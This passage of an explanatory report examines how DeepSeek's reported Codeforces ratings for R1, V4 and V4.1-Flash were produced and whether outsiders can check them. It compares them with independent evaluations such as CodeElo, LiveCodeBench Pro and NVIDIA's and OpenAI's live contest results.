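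On October 17 DeepSeek replaced the model with an update, V4.1-Flash-1017, which has the same architecture and new weights. DeepSeek listed eleven benchmark scores in the announcement but no Codeforces rating. It also left Codeforces ratings out of its summer announcements and published them later in the September report, so it may still publish one for the update. The 3471 rating is for the September weights, which people can still download but which DeepSeek's own service no longer uses.

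### Would 3471 be sixth in the world?

DeepSeek wrote in the V4 report that V4-Pro "currently ranks 23rd among human candidates" on the Codeforces leaderboard. The news site ForkLog reported this as 23rd place among active programmers worldwide. DeepSeek gives no basis for the claim beyond the model's estimated rating of 3206, so it presumably looked up where that rating would fall on the leaderboard. It doesn't say what date the leaderboard is from.

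V4.1-Flash's rating of 3471 would put it sixth in a copy of the top ten from May 2026, shown beside the Codeforces blog post *Deepseek Threat?*. That copy has Benq first with 3792, strapple fifth with 3515 and tourist sixth with 3470. In another copy of the list from 2026, tourist has 3541 and a player called turmax has 3559, and 3471 would be only eighth. Neither copy dates from September, when DeepSeek published the figure.

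One point is also far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. For the weaker models that Quan and colleagues tested, the variation between contests would imply a standard error of 80 to 134 points over 14 contests. DeepSeek does not publish a standard error for V4.1-Flash. If its rating were off by 100 points, the model could be as high as fifth or as low as ninth on the May list.

Even if the model's estimated rating of 3471 is exact, it doesn't put the model in tourist's place, because the two ratings measure different things. Tourist earned 3470 in timed live rounds, with the official judge deciding each submission. If DeepSeek tested V4.1-Flash as it had tested V4, it assigned the model the median human's solving times and judged the submissions with its own tests. The model may well be faster than the median human, which would make 3471 too low. Weak tests or problems the model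 had already seen would make it too high.

The comparison does support the claim that V4.1-Flash, at full effort and under DeepSeek's rules, scores about as well on past contests as the top ten or so human contestants do in live ones.

### Which ratings can be compared

The safest comparisons are between figures that one developer produced with one test. Across developers, small differences carry almost no information.

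| Pair | Difference | Comparable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro at maximum and high effort | 287 | Yes | Same weights, contests and scoring |
| V4-Pro and V4-Flash in April 2026, both at maximum | 154 | Yes | Same test |
| gpt-oss-120b with and without tools | 159 | Yes | Shows the value of the terminal |
| V4.1-Flash and V4-Flash-0731 | 182 | Probably | Same results table, test not described |
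| V4-Flash in April and July 2026 | 237 | Uncertain | The contests may have changed |
| Qwen3-235B and R1 | 27 | No | CodeElo against ten unnamed Div. 2 contests |
| R1 and DeepCoder-14B | 93 | No | The two teams rate the same starting model 310 points apart |
| V3.2-Speciale and gpt-oss-120b with tools | 79 | No | Different testers, and possibly different tools |

R1's 2029 and V4.1-Flash's 3471 belong with the last three pairs. R1's rating comes from Div. 2 contests, with an unknown rule for counting attempts. V4.1-Flash's comes from an internal benchmark that, if it resembles V4's, uses Div. 1 contests, ten submissions and human solving times. DeepSeek has not published a rating for R1 on the newer test. No test of either model could support a claim as precise as the literal reading of the 1,442-point difference, which is that R1 would finish ahead of V4.1-Flash about once in 4,000 contests.

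The improvement is hard to doubt, because the rise from R1's 2029 to 3471 is 1,442 points, almost three times the largest known gap between two ratings of the same model at similar settings. That gap is the 499 points between R1's 2029 and the 1530 that DeepSeek later gave it under a Div. 1 label. But the size of the improvement depends on which R1 rating is the baseline, and measured from 1530 it would be 1,941 points.

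## Can outsiders check these numbers?

In principle, anyone can check these numbers. R1's weights are public, DeepSeek has published its sampling settings, and past Codeforces problems are free to read. An outsider could choose ten contests, have R1 write programs for them, submit the programs to the site and publish every verdict. *LiveCodeBench Pro*, by Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, tested R1 and reports an average cost of $0.0366 per attempt at a problem, so the computing for 16 attempts at each of about 65 problems would cost roughly $38.

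An outsider could produce a new estimate of DeepSeek-R1's rating, but it would not verify the reported one. Without DeepSeek's contests and test cases, an outsider who got a rating of 1800 could not tell whether DeepSeek had made a mistake or had used different contests.

### Rules and limits on Codeforces

Codeforces rules prevent outsiders from checking R1's rating by entering it in live rounds. In September 2024 Mirzayanov announced that contestants in rated rounds, including those taking part out of competition, may not give a problem or any part of it to an AI system to get a solution. They may still use AI to translate problem statements and complete syntax. Outside contests, people may use AI freely for practice and learning, so outsiders could still test R1 on past problems.

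Submitting programs in bulk is harder. In a March 2025 thread started by the Codeforces user nonrice, a commenter wrote that the site had recently introduced a limit of 250 submissions a day. If that is right, one account would need just over four days to submit R1's 1,040 or so programs. DeepSeek's test of V4, with 32 programs for each of 114 problems, would take 15 days for each model and effort level.

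Other users have reason to object to such traffic. In *New bot types on CF* (November 2025), ink65536 complained of unrated accounts that each submitted 50 or 60 programs within about half an hour. ink65536 suspected that someone was training an AI, and asked Mirzayanov to ban the accounts because they were delaying everyone else's submissions.

### CodeElo and the two ratings of o1-mini

CodeElo, which relies on Codeforces' own judge, comes closest to making this kind of test repeatable. Quan and colleagues have published the code that turns verdicts into ranks and ratings. A user enters a range of contest numbers, and the program tests the model on every eligible contest in that range.

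The submission system is not open. To use it, an outsider has to sign an agreement and email it to Alibaba, which reviews the request and issues an access token. Quan and colleagues say they require this to prevent pointless mass submissions and comply with Codeforces' policies. Outsiders may write their own submission system instead, but would have to deal with the site's limits themselves.

CodeElo's first results, from January 2025, covered 33 models. OpenAI's o1-mini came first with a rating of 1578, and Qwen's QwQ-32B-Preview came second with 1261. No other model scored above 710. Qwen produced the ranking, and its own model was the highest-rated open-weight one. Using the official judge limited how far Qwen could have favored its model, though Qwen still chose the contests and the rules.

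DeepSeek's rating of 1820 for o1-mini, published the same month, is 242 points higher than CodeElo's. The choice of division doesn't explain the difference, because the gap grows to 279 points on Div. 2 contests alone. CodeElo wasn't especially strict either, since it allowed up to eight attempts per problem and deducted no points for time. The remaining possible explanations are the particular contests, the programming language, or that DeepSeek used an even more generous rule for attempts or tests that passed programs the official judge would have rejected.

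### An independent rating of R1

*LiveCodeBench Pro* rates R1 at 1442, which is 587 points below DeepSeek's figure and in the top 18% of human contestants. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues collected 584 problems up to April 2025 from Codeforces and other major contests, copying them while the contests were running, before any solutions were online. They asked for programs in C++ and gave each model one attempt per problem. R1 solved 56.3% of the easy problems (rated up to 2000), 9.9% of the medium ones (up to 3000) and none of the hard ones.

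Their rating is based on which problems the model solves, not on how fast it solves them or on a simulated rank. The method treats each problem as an opponent and uses the Elo formula to calculate the model's chance of solving it, with the problem's rating in place of a rival's. The estimate is the rating that best fits the model's successes and failures, combined with a prior assumption about how ratings are distributed. Without the prior, the best fit is the rating at which the expected number of solved problems equals the actual number. For a hypothetical set with ten problems at each of 1200, 1800 and 2400, a model that solved 14 would get about 1745.

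The 587-point gap therefore has to be adjusted for the rules. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues estimate that assuming instant submission adds 200 to 300 points to a rating. Extra attempts can add more. When they gave OpenAI's o4-mini, at medium effort, ten attempts per problem instead of one, its rating rose from 1793 to 2334.

| Assumed rules in DeepSeek's test | R1's rating after adjustment |
|---|---|
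| One attempt, no credit for speed | 1442 |
| One attempt, instant submission | 1642 to 1742 |
| Ten attempts, instant submission | 2183 to 2283 |

The adjustments are rough, since o4-mini is a different model and the two effects may not simply add up. But they show that the rating depends heavily on the rule for attempts, which DeepSeek did not report. If R1 had ten tries at each problem, a rating of 2029 is unsurprising. If it had one, about 300 to 400 points remain unexplained, and the obvious possible causes are newer problems or weaker tests at DeepSeek.

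Newer problems do seem to lower ratings. In the most recent contests that Zheng, Cheng and colleagues examined, o4-mini at high effort fell from above 2300 to around 1900, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost nearly 600 points. They suggest that problem-setters had begun to choose tasks that models do badly on, to discourage cheating. R1's rating also varied by division. It was 1522 in Div. 3, 1191 in Div. 2, and 1055 in rounds combining Div. 1 and Div. 2.

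The 1442 rating is also hard to recalculate. On a fixed set of problems, the formula's rating depends only on how many the model solves. The published percentages imply that the easy and medium tiers have 71 problems each, and that o3-mini solved 67 of those 142 problems and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 68. Their ratings should therefore be almost equal, but they are 1777 and 1992. The ratings must come from a different set of problems than the percentages, or from a different calculation.

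Outside measurements aren't always lower than DeepSeek's. The DeepCoder team (Luo, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested the model they started from and got a rating at least as high as the one DeepSeek reported.

### How far the rules can move a rating

In *When Elo Lies*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues, most of them at Huawei, tried to measure these effects directly. They started with 79 contests from February to September 2025 and kept the 37 for which they could check answers, though their counts by division add up to only 35. The contests they kept had 260 problems. Because the official tests are hidden, they had language models write test inputs and ran official solutions to get the correct outputs. Together with the published samples, this gave them 13,691 tests, about 53 per problem. For problems with several correct answers, they used checking programs written by DeepSeek's R1-0528.

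Zheng, Dong and colleagues tested five models: DeepSeek v3.1, Qwen3-235B, MiniMax-M2, Kimi K2 and o4-mini. Each experiment used eight contests, two from each division.

| What changed | Largest shift | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Order of submissions | 394 (Qwen3-235B, one contest) | 17 to 70 on average for DeepSeek v3.1 |
| Division | 1,122 (DeepSeek v3.1) | 888 for Kimi K2, 554 for MiniMax-M2 |
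| Repeated runs, average of eight contests | 349 (MiniMax-M2) | 215 for DeepSeek v3.1, 29 for Kimi K2 |

The first experiment scored the same programs twice, once with the correct one submitted first and once with all the failures ahead of it. A real contestant would usually fall between the two. On DeepSeek v3.1, the average effect was 17 points with three programs per problem and 70 with nine, so the 394-point effect is an extreme case. Still, the effect grows with the number of programs, and developers now generate 16 or 32 per problem.

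The differences between divisions are larger and harder to interpret. DeepSeek v3.1 averaged 2070 in Div. 2 and 948 in Div. 4, where the problems are easiest. MiniMax-M2 and Kimi K2 both got exactly 1500.5 in Div. 4, probably because the problems were too easy to separate them and they had the same ranks. If so, their ratings reflect the other contestants and the penalties more than the models' ability. Ratings can also differ widely between contests in the same division. DeepSeek v3.1 got 2242 in an Educational round, which the study counts as Div. 2, and 1898 in an ordinary Div. 2 round.

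In Div. 1 contests, a model's rating can depend heavily on whether it solves one problem or none. MiniMax-M2 averaged 2054 over two contests with a standard deviation of 1,352, which implies ratings of about 3010 and 1098. DeepSeek v3.1 also got 1098 in one of its Div. 1 contests, so that may be the rating a model gets there for solving nothing. DeepSeek v3.1 solved one problem in one run of a Div. 1 contest and none in another run of the same contest, and its two ratings differed by 1,348 points. A change of that size in one contest moves an eight-contest average by 169 points.

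These numbers don't measure the uncertainty in DeepSeek's ratings. With only two contests per division, one unlucky problem can largely determine a result. The second and third experiments also used only three programs per problem and always put the failures first, which lowers ratings and makes them depend more on chance. DeepSeek used ten or 14 contests from one division and many more samples, so its averages should vary less. Zheng, Dong and colleagues also acknowledge that the generated tests may pass wrong programs and inflate ratings. But the study shows that a rating from a few contests, with the rules unstated, could differ by hundreds of points from another rating of the same model.

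### Checks by Codeforces users

Contestants started testing R1 within days of its release. One user gave it six problems, three of them rated 1700, one 1800, one 1900 and one too new to have a rating. R1 solved three, one of them after an extra prompt, and failed the other three after four or five attempts each. The contest numbers date the solved problems to 2021 and early 2022, and the failed ones to December 2024 and January 2025. Contamination would produce this pattern, but the failed problems also seem to have been harder. A person with R1's reported rating of 2029 would have about a 7% chance of failing both the 1800 and the 1900 problem in a contest, so the trial is at best mild evidence against DeepSeek's figure.

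*The Anti-LLM Evaluation Report for Codeforces Round 1000 (Div. 2)*, by the problem-setter chromate00, estimates that OpenAI's o1 would have scored 498 points in that round, for a rating of 911. The post gives OpenAI's own figure as 1673. But the organizers had tried o1 on draft problems and replaced or changed some that it solved, so the 911 reflects its performance on problems chosen partly because it failed them.

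That result was superseded the same day, when a commenter got o1 to solve the first five problems, which the commenter estimated was enough for a rating above 2200. Another user gave o1 the fifth problem with a very similar prompt, and it failed after reasoning for less than ten seconds, compared with more than seven minutes in the successful attempt. R1's results on the round also varied. One commenter saw it solve only the first problem, while chromate00 got it to solve the first four by giving it verdicts, a summary of failed approaches and a counterexample.

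Outsiders have had more success when a developer's submissions were public. In December 2023 a researcher identified the Codeforces accounts that Google DeepMind was using to test AlphaCode 2 because their names all combined an adjective with a noun, usually an animal. The researcher went through the submissions for 11 contests, counted the wrong ones before each success and looked up where the scores would have ranked. By this method, AlphaCode 2 had a rating of about 1630 and solved 43% of the problems.

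AlphaCode 2's contest records show that speed raised its performance rating. In one round it performed at 2196, although people rated as low as 1640 had solved the same problems. The records also show that Codeforces declared one of the chosen contests unrated halfway through, which probably led many contestants to stop. Outsiders can't find such details for R1, because DeepSeek judged its programs on private tests and left no public submissions.

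### Outside tests of DeepSeek V4

The US government has tested V4-Pro but has not checked its Codeforces rating. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran the model on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It reproduced DeepSeek's result on one of them, the science test GPQA-Diamond, to make sure it had set up the model correctly.

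CAISI concluded that V4-Pro performs about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old, whereas DeepSeek's own results put it level with models only two months old. V4-Pro did worst on tests absent from DeepSeek's report, such as PortBench, a private software test on which it scored 44% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 60%. But it scored 96% or 97% on three sets of contest mathematics, probably the tests in the suite most similar to Codeforces problems, and beat Opus 4.6 on all three. The evaluation therefore casts much more doubt on DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks than on its contest results.

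*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer check. The NVIDIA researchers ran several open-weight models on contest problems with their own software instead of copying the developers' figures. The table lists their single-attempt results beside the developers' ratings. Its first two contests are the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), for school students, and the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC).

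| Model | Developer's rating | IOI 2025 (% of points) | ICPC 2025 (% solved) | LiveCodeBench Pro (% solved) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 2463 | 40.7 | 45.8 | 66.4 |
| V4-Flash, maximum effort | 3052 | 55.3 | 65.8 | 69.5 |
| V4-Pro, maximum effort | 3206 | 56.8 | 69.6 | 78.2 |

The order is the same in every column, which supports the developers' ranking of these three models. The gaps between the models are less consistent. V4-Flash's rating is 589 points above gpt-oss-120b's, but it solved only 3.1 percentage points more of the problems on *LiveCodeBench Pro*. All three sets of problems are also older than V4, so these results can't rule out contamination.

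### Contests held after the model was finished

A new contest removes that doubt, because nobody can train a model on unreleased problems. Ficek and colleagues ran their system during IOI 2026, before the problems became public, and scored 535.4 out of 600. The best human scored 498.27, and a gold medal required 361.12. Like the contestants, the system had two five-hour sessions and up to 50 submissions per problem. It had no internet access.

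It had far more computing power, with up to 760 NVIDIA GB300 processors. For each problem, it wrote 200 candidate programs in each of the first four rounds and 1,000 in the fifth. It submitted ten programs per round and used the scores to guide the next round. The underlying model was a version of NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron-3-Ultra, further trained on solutions by another open-weight model, GLM-5.2.

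The IOI did not supervise the run or include it in the official rankings, so the account of the conditions comes from NVIDIA. The run outscored the best human contestant, but the lowest of five later runs, which used a more general version of the method, would have fallen just short of first place. Those five scores averaged 521.72 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8.

OpenAI's system won more publicly at the 2026 World Tour Finals of AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), it solved all five algorithm problems without internet access and scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the best human. One problem took it about three hours and several failed attempts. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that none of the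 12 human finalists solved two of the five, and that OpenAI also won the heuristic division, where contestants try to find the best solution they can to an open-ended task. The match was an exhibition at an event that OpenAI sponsored.

AI systems have also entered AtCoder's regular heuristic contests. An agent from the company Sakana AI used models from several companies and came first in a four-hour contest against 804 people, and the standings are public.

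These results show that an AI system can solve unseen problems before a real deadline and outscore the best humans present. An estimated rating can support that claim only with assumptions about contamination, tests and solving time. But one contest is a small sample, and the winners were whole systems with large computing budgets. Outsiders can rerun DeepSeek's models, which have no comparable live result, but not OpenAI's system, because its weights are private.

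To save time at IOI 2026, Ficek and colleagues at NVIDIA used a compressed version of their open-weight model, which had earned 52.8% of the points on the 2025 problems with single attempts. V4-Pro earned 56.8% on the same problems. Given enough attempts and feedback, the compressed model outscored every human in the new contest. This indirect comparison makes it plausible that V4-Pro would rate near the top of the human scale, but it can't confirm the rating of 3206, which DeepSeek calculated from ten randomly chosen submissions per problem and without feedback.
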